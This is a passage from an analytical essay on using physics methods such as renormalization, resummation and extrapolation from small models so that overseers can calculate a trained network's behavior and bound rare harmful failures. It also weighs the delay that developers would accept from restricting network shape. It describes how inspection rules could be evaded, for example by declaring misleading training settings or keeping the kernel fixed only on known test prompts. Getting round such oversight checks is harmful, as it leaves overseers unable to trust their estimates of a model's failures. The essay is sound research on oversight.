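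To help an overseer, a method has to handle real data, describe one particular trained network, and estimate its own error. None of the physicists' methods yet does all three for a strongly coupled network. Dynamical mean-field theory has had the most success so far among methods that calculate a network's behavior from equations, but even it requires a wide network.

### Why perturbation series fail

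Let x be a standard Gaussian number, and consider the average of exp(−gx⁴). When g is zero, the average is 1. A small positive g adds the simplest kind of interaction to a Gaussian theory, and finite width adds a similar term to the theory of a network. Expanding the exponential and averaging each term gives

1 − 3g + 52.5g² − 1,732.5g³ + …

At g = 0.01, the true average is 0.97405. The terms shrink from 0.03 at first order to 0.0004 at seventh order, then grow. The sum is most accurate after the sixth order, with an error of about 0.0002. After 20 orders it is about 3.45, which is impossible for an average of numbers between 0 and 1.

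The series fails because the average is infinite for any negative g. A power series that converged for small positive g would also have to converge for equally small negative g, so this one never converges. It is an asymptotic series, which improves up to roughly order 1/(16g) and then gets worse. At g = 0.1 it is useless from the start, giving 0.70 after one correction and 1.23 after two, when the true value is 0.858.

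Some effects don't appear in the series. As n grows, exp(−n) shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, so it contributes zero at every order of an expansion in 1/n. Yet it isn't zero at finite n, and at n = 10 it is about one in 22,000. If the probability of some failure fell exponentially with a network's width n, no number of corrections in 1/n would reveal it.

### Getting more out of a failing series

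Resummation uses the same coefficients to get a better answer. The Padé method replaces the series with a ratio of two polynomials that reproduces the known terms. For the first two corrections above, the ratio is

(1 + 14.5g) / (1 + 17.5g)

Unlike a polynomial, this ratio doesn't blow up as g grows. More corrections allow higher-degree ratios, which are more accurate.

| Method | g = 0.01 | g = 0.1 |
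|---|---|---|
| True average | 0.97405 | 0.858 |
| Series with three corrections | 0.97352 | −0.51 |
| Series with four corrections | 0.97436 | 7.9 |
| Padé ratio from three corrections | 0.97396 | 0.834 |
| Padé ratio from four corrections | 0.97407 | 0.869 |

For this function, a theorem also guarantees that the true value lies between the two Padé ratios, so the method gives a strict error bound even at g = 0.1, where the series is useless. Most functions have no such theorem, and physicists instead estimate the error from how much successive ratios disagree.

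Borel resummation deals directly with the growth of the coefficients. In this example, the coefficient at order k grows roughly as k! × 16^k, so dividing each one by k! leaves a series that converges for small g. The theorist finds the function this series represents, extends it to larger values, and reverses the division with an integral. The result is ambiguous if the extended function becomes infinite somewhere along the path of the integral, which typically happens when all the terms have the same sign. Physicists have combined the Borel and Padé methods to calculate how magnets and fluids behave near critical points from only a few terms.

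A simple kind of resummation works on random networks. In the deep linear network from the first section, the relative variance of the squared signal is (1 + 2/n)^L − 1. When the network is deep, the largest part of this at order k in 1/n is (2L/n)^k / k!, and adding up these parts for every k gives

exp(2L/n) − 1

With 256 layers of 256 neurons, this formula gives 639%, close to the exact value of 633%, while the first correction alone gives 200%. Hanin and Nica's result for ReLU networks, exp(5L/n), has the same form. So some averages can still be calculated when L/n is large. But when randomly initialized networks differ this much, an overseer can learn little about a particular network from an average.

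Nobody seems to have applied Borel or Padé resummation to a trained network. One obstacle is that both need several terms, and Roberts and Yaida stop after the first correction.

### How renormalization works

Renormalization, the description of a system at increasingly coarse scales, is easiest to follow in a row of small magnets. Each magnet points up or down, and neighbors tend to align with a strength K, the coupling. One round of renormalization has three steps:

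1. Choose which details to remove, in this case every second magnet.
2. Average over all the ways those magnets could point.
3. Treat the remaining magnets as neighbors and find the coupling K′ that gives them the same statistics as before.

For this row, the result is exact:

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

If K starts at 1, four rounds reduce it to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and then 0.013. The strongly coupled row has become a weakly coupled one, whose neighbors were originally 16 places apart. No step required K to be small, which is why physicists can use renormalization where perturbation theory fails.

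Physicists call a coupling irrelevant if it shrinks as the description gets coarser, and relevant if it grows. Materials that differ only in irrelevant couplings behave alike at large scales, a phenomenon known as universality.

The row of magnets is unusually easy because removing magnets leaves a system of the same kind. On a two-dimensional grid, removing magnets creates direct couplings between distant ones. Greenspan and colleagues point out that a theorist can discard these couplings, but then the coarse description no longer gives exact results.

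### Choosing a scale

Theorists have not agreed on which of several candidates to use as the scale when renormalizing a neural network, whereas in magnets the obvious choice is distance. In *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024) ask of any renormalization scheme what its scale is, which theory it starts from, and whether it makes anything easier to calculate.

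| Scale | What coarse-graining removes | Where theorists have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Details of the signals in earlier layers | Wide networks at small L/n |
| Input resolution | Small differences between inputs | Random networks with one hidden layer |
| Width | Interactions that fade as the network gets wider | Mainly random networks |
| Blocks of neurons | Differences between neurons in the same block | Small trained networks |
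| Strength of patterns in the data | Patterns too weak for the network to learn | Infinitely wide or weakly interacting networks |

Roberts and Yaida follow statistics from layer to layer, so their scale is depth. Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) use width instead in *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points*. They treat the infinitely wide network as a fixed point, which is a theory that coarse-graining leaves unchanged, and finite width as a source of interactions around it. This is mainly a new interpretation of the expansion in 1/n, where n is the width. It could help theorists classify which interactions matter, but it still requires a wide network.

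Grouping neurons into blocks is closest to what physicists do with magnets. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) combines 500 neurons into 250 blocks in networks that "grok", meaning they suddenly start to generalize long after fitting their training data. It describes each network with two couplings and fits a linear rule for how these change when neurons become blocks. The networks are trained, which is rare in this literature. But the rule is fitted across a collection of networks, and two couplings may leave out whatever makes a particular network dangerous.

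Theorists can also coarse-grain training itself by looking for a few aggregate quantities whose future values can be predicted from their current values, without tracking individual weights. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) gives conditions under which such a description is exact and tests the resulting equations on a finite-width ReLU network. Where those conditions fail, theorists would need an approximate description, and overseers would need to know its error.

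### An equation that does not assume weak coupling

Physicists have an exact equation, named after Wetterich and Morris, for how a system's statistics change with scale. It relies on a regulator, an extra term that holds back fluctuations coarser than a chosen cutoff. Lowering the cutoff lets these fluctuations in gradually, and the equation gives the effect of each small change:

change in the description = ½ × the sum, over all fluctuations, of (change in the regulator) × (the system's full response)

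The equation doesn't require any quantity to be small, but it does not close, because the change in the pairwise statistics depends on the four-way statistics, which depend on the six-way ones, and so on. Physicists usually truncate this chain, often without a firm estimate of the error.

Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2021), in *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*, applied the equation to random networks with one hidden layer and a special activation function. Theorists know these networks' pairwise statistics exactly at every width, and Erbin and colleagues used them to infer the higher-order statistics, with some further approximations.

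They predicted how the strength of the four-way interaction depends on σ, the spread of the random weights. For networks with a single input number, the strength should be proportional to a power of σ with an exponent of magnitude 3. In simulations at ten widths from 2 to 1,000, the fitted exponents had magnitudes between 2.92 and 3.04. The agreement at width 2 looks impressive because an expansion in 1/n isn't expected to be accurate for such a narrow network.

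However, this experiment doesn't show that the equation can handle strong interactions in general. In this architecture, doubling σ has the same effect as doubling the input and then doubling the output, apart from a constant bias. The exponent therefore follows from a change of units at any width, and Erbin and colleagues find that dimensional analysis entirely determines the change with σ. The experiment also involved no training or real data, and they leave the effect of learning to future work.

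### Using the data to set the scale

The most quantitative results come from ordering patterns by how easily a network learns them. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues begin with an infinitely wide network, whose kernel splits the target into independent components. If the kernel gives a component strength v, the network learns a fraction of it equal to

v / (v + κ/P)

where P is the number of training examples and κ is the amount of noise that the learner assumes in the targets. When κ/P is 0.001, the network learns 91% of a component with strength 0.01 but only 9% of one with strength 0.0001.

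Howard, Jefferson and colleagues remove the components that are too weak to learn and calculate their effect on the rest. In the simplest case, removing them only changes κ, much as extra noise in the data would. In harder cases, the effective noise also depends on the input. The researchers distinguish this method from earlier analogies between renormalization and learning, which, as far as they know, had not been used to calculate how well a network generalizes.

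In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) add an interaction, U, which can represent either finite width or a change to the loss function. They remove the weakest components a few at a time and track how κ and U change. In simulations where the components' strengths followed a power law, as they do in many real datasets, this method predicted the network's errors better than either the infinite-width theory or its first correction. The largest remaining discrepancies were in components on the border between learnable and unlearnable.

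They also used the method to relate networks trained on different amounts of data. With κ at about 4, the infinite-width formula puts the border near component 100 for 1,000 examples and near component 56 for 500 examples with the same settings. Halving κ would make up for the missing data if there were no interaction. Because there is one, they used renormalization to adjust both κ and U. The network with 500 examples then had almost the same errors as the one with 1,000 on the components the two networks shared.

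Peraza Coppola and colleagues call this an artificial form of transfer, because developers want to predict large runs from small ones. It also relied on strong regularization, a heavy penalty on fitting the data closely. In that approximation, training and test error are identical, so the theory can't yet describe overfitting.

A bigger limitation for this question is that their equations assume U is small. Renormalization improved on the first correction, but the networks were already weakly coupled. They found that the interaction matters less as the amount of data grows, which would be good news for overseers if it also held for large models. However, they warn that its effect fades so slowly that it remains significant with any realistic amount of data. They leave the comparison with real networks to future work.

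### The hope of worst-case guarantees

In February 2026, Greenspan and colleagues published a research agenda called scale-aware interpretability, which aims to turn renormalization into a tool for inspecting trained networks. Existing tools such as sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. A small dictionary might have a single feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, so the dictionary's size acts as a crude scale. But researchers cannot bound how much of the network's behavior a given dictionary leaves out, and the agenda starts from this weakness.

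The agenda aims for a bound showing that, once an overseer knows the coarse features, no change confined to the discarded details can alter a chosen behavior by more than a small amount, ε. The bound would cover even unlikely changes that could be catastrophic. It would apply to one particular trained network, and overseers could use it without guessing which phrase might trigger a failure. If ε were small enough, they could rule out failures that no realistic amount of testing would find.

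No such bound exists yet for a realistic network. Greenspan and colleagues propose starting with toy models trained on synthetic data whose hierarchy of features is known in advance, then building a general tool. They expect strict separation between scales to hold in toy models and under restricted conditions, but acknowledge that guarantees may weaken in real systems. They think a probabilistic guarantee is more achievable than a strict one. To rule out a rare failure, however, a probabilistic guarantee would have to be less likely to be wrong than the failure is to occur.

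It is also hard to know which details are safe to discard. Suppose a feature has a value of 1 on one prompt in a million and 0 on all the others. Its variance is about 0.000001, so a method that ranks features by variance would discard it early, with almost no effect on the average error. But if the feature triggers a harmful response on that one prompt, an analysis that discards it would miss the cause.

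Greenspan and colleagues describe a related danger, couplings that physicists call "dangerously irrelevant" because they shrink under coarse-graining but still decisively affect large-scale behavior. They propose carefully choosing which behaviors to preserve, since whether a detail is relevant depends on what someone wants to predict. An overseer following this advice would rank features by their effect on harmful responses instead of by variance. But measuring that effect requires finding the prompts that activate each feature, and the guarantee was supposed to make searching for rare prompts unnecessary.

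### Whether anyone has justified the cutoff

In online discussions of the agenda, one physicist objected that its proponents had neither named nor justified a regulator. In particle physics, naive calculations often give infinite answers because they include arbitrarily fine scales, where the theory may not apply. Physicists use a regulator, such as a cutoff at some scale, and then adjust the couplings to match measurements so that the predictions no longer depend on the cutoff. They can defend the cutoff because they know roughly where their theory stops being valid. The physicist asked what the equivalent was for a network, and suspected that quantities such as 1/n and L/n only count the orders of an expansion.

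A proponent replied that L/n can serve as one cutoff and the data can supply another, but agreed that nobody has worked out how the two fit together. Materials have a natural cutoff because nothing in them is finer than the spacing between atoms, and the proponents hope to find something similar in AI systems.

The objection is strong against the broad agenda, which doesn't yet specify a scale. It is weaker against the work that orders patterns by strength, because the number of training examples determines which patterns the network can't learn. That cutoff has a clear meaning and follows from the theory. But the details that matter for safety are the ones the network does learn, and the cutoff doesn't determine which of those an overseer can ignore.

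Another critic doubted that renormalization suits transformers, because attention by design mixes information from a wide range of scales. A proponent answered that physicists can also renormalize systems with long-range interactions, and that distance could be defined by something other than position in the text. That may be true, but somebody still has to find a definition of distance that keeps the coarse description simple.

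### Simulating small models and extrapolating

When physicists can't solve the equations for quarks, they simulate them on a grid of points in space and time. They repeat the simulation on finer grids and extrapolate to a spacing of zero, which gives the mass of the proton to within a few percent. The extrapolation is trustworthy partly because theory predicts how the error shrinks as the spacing does.

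The counterpart for networks is to train small models and extrapolate to large ones. Developers already do this when they use scaling laws to predict a large model's loss, or use μP to transfer a learning rate from a small model to a large one. The method works with real data because the small models can train on the same data as the large one.

Its weakness is that theory doesn't reliably predict how fast the error shrinks as the width n grows. Suppose the loss is 2.60 at a width of 1,000 and 2.50 at a width of 2,000. The infinite-width loss is 2.40 if the excess over it falls as 1/n, but 2.26 if the excess falls as 1/√n. Vyas and colleagues found that the power of n differed from task to task, so developers have to measure it by training models of several sizes. They can then check the extrapolation against a somewhat larger model. This gives a practical error estimate but not a guarantee,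 since Ghosh and colleagues showed that results can look settled and still change at larger widths.

Extrapolation also applies only to properties that small and large models share. If a harmful behavior first appears above a certain size, small models show no sign of it.

### Models that theorists can solve exactly

In 1944 the physicist Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional grid of magnets exactly. Physicists could then check their approximations against a strongly coupled system, and they found that a popular one was badly wrong near the temperature where magnetism disappears.

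Deep linear networks play a similar role for neural networks. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, a and b, and has to learn a multiplier s. If the weights start out equal, their product u = ab changes at the rate

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

The solution is an S-shaped curve. Starting from 0.001, u grows slowly, then rapidly, then slowly again as it approaches its target s. It reaches half its target at time 1.3 when s = 3, and at time 3.5 when s = 1. A larger linear network learns each pattern in its data along a separate S-shaped curve, provided its starting weights line up with the patterns. It therefore learns the strong patterns before the weak ones, in distinct steps.

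This is strong feature learning. When s = 3, each weight grows about 55-fold, and the solution is still exact. But a linear network can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has, so it can't learn even the simple rule from the previous section, in which one signal is the product of two others. With squared error, its training also depends on the data only through the correlations between pairs of quantities, so it would learn the same weights from photographs as from random noise with the same correlations.

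More elaborate solvable models make predictions that transfer. For example, the scaling exponents that Bordelon and colleagues derived matched those of nonlinear networks on several simple tasks. A solvable model can be solved without approximation error, but its solution doesn't indicate when a real network departs from the model.

### Looking for a weakly coupled equivalent

A duality is an exact translation between two descriptions of the same system. For the two-dimensional grid of magnets, a duality found by Kramers and Wannier pairs each coupling K with another, K*:

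tanh K* = exp(−2K)

A grid with K = 1 corresponds to one with K* = 0.14. Physicists can therefore do the calculation on the weakly coupled grid, where a few terms are enough, and translate the answer back to the strongly coupled one.

The closest analogue for neural networks is the choice between describing the weights and describing the functions they produce, which some physicists call a duality. A narrow random network produces a complicated distribution over functions, but its weights are independent Gaussians at any width, so the weight description is simple at initialization. Training removes this advantage because it makes the weights depend on one another and on the data.

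Nobody seems to have found a duality that turns a strongly coupled trained network into a weakly coupled system. Even if someone did, the simple description might be hard to interpret. Greenspan and colleagues note that for the grid of magnets at its critical point, coarse-graining that combines only nearby variables in the dual description mixes distant magnets in the original. This would matter more to an overseer looking for the mechanism behind failures than to one who wanted only a failure rate.

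### Which methods have transferred best

Among the alternatives to mean-field theory, extrapolation from small models has the strongest record, because developers already rely on it for deployed models. Solvable models come next, because some of their predictions hold in nonlinear networks. Renormalization ranks third on results, but it is the only one of these methods whose proponents aim for a guarantee about an individual trained network.

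| Rank | Method | Real data | One particular trained network | Error estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extrapolating from small models | Yes | Only for behavior that models of different sizes share | Measured by training a larger model |
| 2 | Exactly solvable models | Only through simple statistics | Linear networks only | None for real networks |
| 3 | Renormalization | So far mostly synthetic data with realistic patterns | Not yet; results describe averages or collections of networks | Comparison with simulations, with strict bounds as a goal |
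| 4 | Resummation | No known use | No known use | Strict bounds for some functions, but only with several terms of a series |
| 5 | Dualities | No known use | No known use | Unnecessary if the translation is exact, but nobody has found one |

Extrapolating from small models does little to weaken premise 3, because developers measure how those models behave instead of calculating it, and they can miss rare failures just as they do when they test a large model. Renormalization could weaken the premise much more, but theorists would first have to make it work on a strongly coupled trained network and bound the error there.

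## Whether developers would accept the price

Until one of those methods works on a strongly coupled trained network, overseers who want to calculate a model's behavior have to ask its developer to give up some capability. Using a network shape close to current practice would set a developer back by weeks, a shorter delay than one leading developer has already accepted for other safety reasons. Much stricter requirements could set it back by years.

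### From extra computation to lost time

Algorithms keep improving, so a developer with a less efficient design can still reach a given capability with the same amount of computation, but later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and estimated that the training computation needed to reach a given point on it falls about sixfold a year.

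If a restriction multiplies the computation needed by c, progress makes up for it after

delay = 365 days × log c / log 6

Forgoing a saving of s multiplies the compute needed by c = 1/(1 − s). CompleteP saved 11.8% over μP at the best shape, so forgoing it gives c = 1/0.882 = 1.134 and a delay of about 26 days. At 179 layers the saving was 34.4%, which gives c = 1/0.656 = 1.524 and a delay of about 86 days. These figures illustrate a constant-factor increase in compute, but they don't measure how much extra compute lazy training would need.

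The table also converts the penalties for different shapes given in the section on width and depth. The last two rows are based on rough extrapolations that may be too high.

| What the developer gives up | Computation needed | Delay at 3-fold progress a year | At 6-fold | At 36-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompleteP, at the best shape | 1.13 times | 42 days | 26 days | 13 days |
| The best shape, for GPT-3's (L/n = 0.008) | 1.2 times | 61 days | 37 days | 19 days |
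| CompleteP, at 179 layers | 1.52 times | 140 days | 86 days | 43 days |
| The best shape, for L/n = 0.0016 | 6 times | 1.6 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| The best shape, for L/n = 0.0003 | 110 times | 4.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |

The rate of progress is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had to estimate how capability rises with computation from only three families of Llama models, and their estimates of the rate ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year. The 3-fold column uses an older estimate, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites.

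Progress may also have sped up since then. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. If improvement in algorithmic efficiency has sped up as much, efficiency now rises 36-fold a year, and every delay is half as long. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found a bigger change at OpenAI, where pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. That figure can't be used directly in the formula, because larger training runs also lower the loss.

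The delay also depends on which kind of progress makes up for the restriction. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, a gain of only about 24% a year. At that rate, forgoing 11.8% gives up about seven months of progress in model design, and forgoing 34.4% gives up almost two years. A wide, shallow network can use better data as readily as a deep one, so the shorter delays seem fairer for a restriction on shape. They are less safe to assume for lazy training, because improvements that work by helping a network learn features might not help it at all.

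The delay from lazy training may also grow with scale. For the function on a circle in Bordelon and colleagues' solvable model, the multiplier grows with computation C as C^(1/5), so each tenfold increase in computation would add about 94 days to the delay. Language models might behave quite differently, but a single figure in days would not show any such growth.

A developer could instead spend more money. On a $1 billion training run, making up for the two savings would cost about $134 million or $524 million.

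### Compared with the delays now proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help improve future ones. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. The 86 days in the table fall within that range, and the 26 days are less than half its lower end.

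But a day of delay can slow AI progress more or less depending on the kind of delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) models how several delays would change the date at which AI fully automates AI research. Waiting 60 to 90 days after every improvement would push that date back by about two months. Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but in the model this pushes the date back by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

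A fixed loss of efficiency would affect research as well as the final training run. If every experiment takes 13% more computation, a developer with the same chips can run about 12% fewer experiments, so its own progress may slow. The formula leaves this out, so 26 days could be an underestimate.

Faster progress increases the most that a developer can lose by waiting, but it shortens the time needed to make up for a constant-factor loss in efficiency. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, it improves 1.6-fold in 90 days. At 36-fold a year, it improves 2.4-fold over the same period.

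### Who bears the cost under competition

Developers would probably find a waiting period easier to accept. Amodei's would bind every company at the frontier, it ends on a known date, and it does not in itself stop a company from selling the new model while it waits. A loss of efficiency returns with every training run. If the restricted model also has to be larger to match its rivals, it returns with every answer the model gives, and an unrestricted competitor can charge less for as long as the restriction lasts. (Wide, shallow networks are an exception in part, since they need less computation to run than deep ones of the same size.)

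A company would also be more tempted to cheat on a rule requiring an inefficient design than on a waiting period. Secretly dropping the design saves money on everything the company trains afterward, while secretly skipping one waiting period gains it a few weeks of one model's help with research.

Anthropic's conduct gives some idea of what a developer will accept. Besides the six-week delay, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it is moving more than 100 additional people into alignment, security and safeguards, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 26-day delay would use up over a quarter of a three-month lead, and an 86-day delay would use up nearly all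 of it.

So the smallest losses from restricting shape are within the range that one company has accepted voluntarily. But that company expected better protection of its model's weights and better alignment in return. Developers can't yet expect such definite benefits from theory-based oversight of a trained language model.

### What the current proposals restrict

None of the prominent proposals of late 2026 limits architecture or training so that people can analyze the result. Amodei's five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, the waiting period, and capability thresholds that a developer may cross only with matching gains in safety and security. Anthropic's voluntary steps don't mention width, depth or parameterization either. Some statute or company framework may contain a narrower rule, but it has not been part of this debate.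 The closest proposal is Korbak and colleagues' request that developers consider the readability of a model's reasoning when they choose an architecture.

One proposal could reward tractable networks without requiring them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests that developers share a measure of how well their pretrained models predict text, and use it to set common safety standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes the idea as a commitment by each company not to cross a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior has reached a milestone. A developer whose networks were easier to analyze might reach the milestone sooner and be free to go on, so it would choose tractability out of self-interest. This works only if the milestone rewards real understanding of trained models, which the theory would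 have to supply.

### Why a declared setting is not enough

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the computation that companies spend on improving capabilities. They want the rule to keep working even if companies reframe their work to avoid it, and they want experts to mostly agree on how it applies. Both are sensible tests for a restriction on training too.

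Inspectors could usually agree on whether a network follows a rule about width and depth. In an ordinary dense network, they can read both from the dimensions of the weight matrices, although loops and mixtures of experts make it less clear what to count. Preventing evasion would be harder, because a developer could chain several permitted networks together.

Richness is much harder to regulate, because a regulator would have to specify the starting weights and the learning rate along with γ. Consider the model with two weights whose output is the change in their product since the start of training, divided by γ. With γ = 10 and both weights starting at 1, the kernel grows elevenfold. A developer could instead declare γ = 0.01, start both weights at about 0.032, and use a learning rate 1,000 times smaller. The network would then count as lazy by its declared γ, but its outputs during training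 would be almost exactly the same and its kernel would still grow about elevenfold.

Training length also matters. Atanasov and colleagues show that when γ is large, a network's features don't change noticeably until the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps reaches about γ. With γ = 10 and a learning rate of 0.001, that takes roughly 10,000 steps, so the same declared settings can change the features substantially in a long run but hardly at all in a short one.

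Even a small γ does not guarantee that the kernel stays fixed. With squared error, the loss first rises sharply and then falls at learning rates in a narrow band around γ². The fall is a sign that the kernel has changed, because the error of a linear model with a fixed kernel would keep growing at any learning rate above its stability limit.

### Measuring how far the features moved

A rule about feature learning would therefore have to measure the result of training. The simplest test compares the trained network's output with a linear prediction. An inspector can calculate this prediction, the first two terms of the Taylor series, from the starting and final weights.

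In the two-weight model, the trained network outputs 1. The prediction is 0.998 for γ = 0.01 and 0.46 for γ = 10, so the test easily separates the two cases. In a large model, testing each prompt would take roughly twice the computation of an ordinary answer, and the inspector would not need a kernel.

This test shows whether the final network is close to linear in its weights on the prompts tried. To calculate outputs from the training data, overseers also need the kernel to have stayed nearly fixed throughout the run, so they have to measure it at intervals. For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, each prompt and chosen output gives a list of 175 billion slopes. At four bytes per number, the lists for 1,000 prompts take up about 700 terabytes. Overseers could compress each list to a million random combinations of its entries. The compressed lists would take up 4 gigabytes in total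 and preserve the similarities between prompts to within about 0.1% of their largest possible size.

The feature kernel takes even fewer resources to compute, because it requires only the signals inside the network. Storing those signals from all 96 layers for the last token of each of the 1,000 prompts takes about 5 gigabytes. These are rough storage estimates for a single measurement, but they suggest that computation would not be the main obstacle.

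Giving inspectors access would probably be a burden for developers. An inspector needs the starting weights, a way to confirm that training began from them, and saved copies of the weights from later stages. The test prompts have to stay secret, or a developer could keep the kernel fixed on those prompts while letting it change on others. Evaluators with employee-like access, as in Amodei's proposal, could do this work. Companies may resist sharing the details. Pachocki acknowledges that even publishing OpenAI's loss measurements gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

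Somebody would also have to set a limit on how much the kernel may change. No experiment has shown how much change makes a safety calculation unreliable, and a small group of neurons could learn something dangerous while barely affecting the average. Experts would have little basis for agreeing on a limit until theorists can connect it to an error that matters.

Finally, a rule has to specify which models it covers. If it covered only training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and efficiency improved sixfold in a year, a run of about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations would produce the same capability a year later without being covered. The threshold would have to keep falling to cover models of the same capability.

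### If only one developer holds back

If only one company adopts the restriction, the most capable models may come from companies that haven't. Those models would be no easier to analyze, and the careful company would have less influence. Amodei concedes part of this point in explaining Anthropic's strategy, which is to set an example that other companies will follow because they compete for the same staff and customers. The example is more influential when the leading company sets it, but being ahead also speeds up the field.

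Competition for recruits might still lead developers to adopt tractable networks. Amodei says he asked recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they had turned down, and that those companies then took more interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's success. The strategy also depends on recruits caring about the practice, and they would have more reason to care about an architecture that had helped someone find a dangerous failure.

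A national rule would solve the problem among American companies but not abroad. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports from Amodei's essay that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. At sixfold progress a year, a restriction would use up a six-month lead if it multiplied the computation needed by 2.4, and a twelve-month lead if it multiplied it by 6. Keeping GPT-3's shape would multiply it by far less. An L/n of 0.0016 would be at the upper end of that range, and lazy training could exceed the range if the extra computation it needs grew with scale. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and that this probably requires an international agreement.

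Developers would also try to make up the loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates from openly released models that when the quality of pretraining stays the same, capability still rises about half as fast as usual, mainly through later training. If this holds for the leading companies, a restriction on pretraining would reduce capability less than the table implies. But much of the learning would then happen in stages that the restriction didn't cover.

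### Better uses for the money

A company that gives up efficiency has less to spend on other safety work. At an assumed $1 million per researcher per year, the $134 million from the earlier example would pay for 134 researchers, slightly more than the group Anthropic is now moving into safety and security. The researchers could look for failures in the models people already use, or work on the missing theory. That currently seems a better use of the money, because no published method turns a small L/n into a reliable estimate of rare failures in a trained language model.

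The comparison is less one-sided when the restriction requires almost no sacrifice. For example, a developer that already prefers a network 100 times as wide as it is deep gives up little by promising to keep that ratio.

### Time for theory to mature

The case for restricting training early is that architectures change faster than theory develops. If developers move to looped or much deeper designs, theorists may finish a theory of networks that nobody uses any more. An early restriction would keep the most capable models analytically tractable, and regulators could relax it as the mathematics improved, much as Ada's designers relaxed their restrictions on real-time software.

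A one-time setback of 26 days would do little to achieve what Amodei (2026) wants in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which is for capabilities to advance slowly enough that work on preventing risks can keep up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day wait as hopelessly short. Theorists would benefit mainly from a stable kind of network to study.

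A rule could also require the wrong restriction. A rule written in 2019 might well have required lazy training, which was the best-understood setting at the time but which many theorists now regard as a poor guide to real networks. Developers could avoid this by training smaller research models under several restrictions and checking which restrictions help overseers predict failures. A research model trained with 1% of a frontier run's computation would add 1% to the training cost, though it could not show how the restriction affects behavior that appears only at full size.
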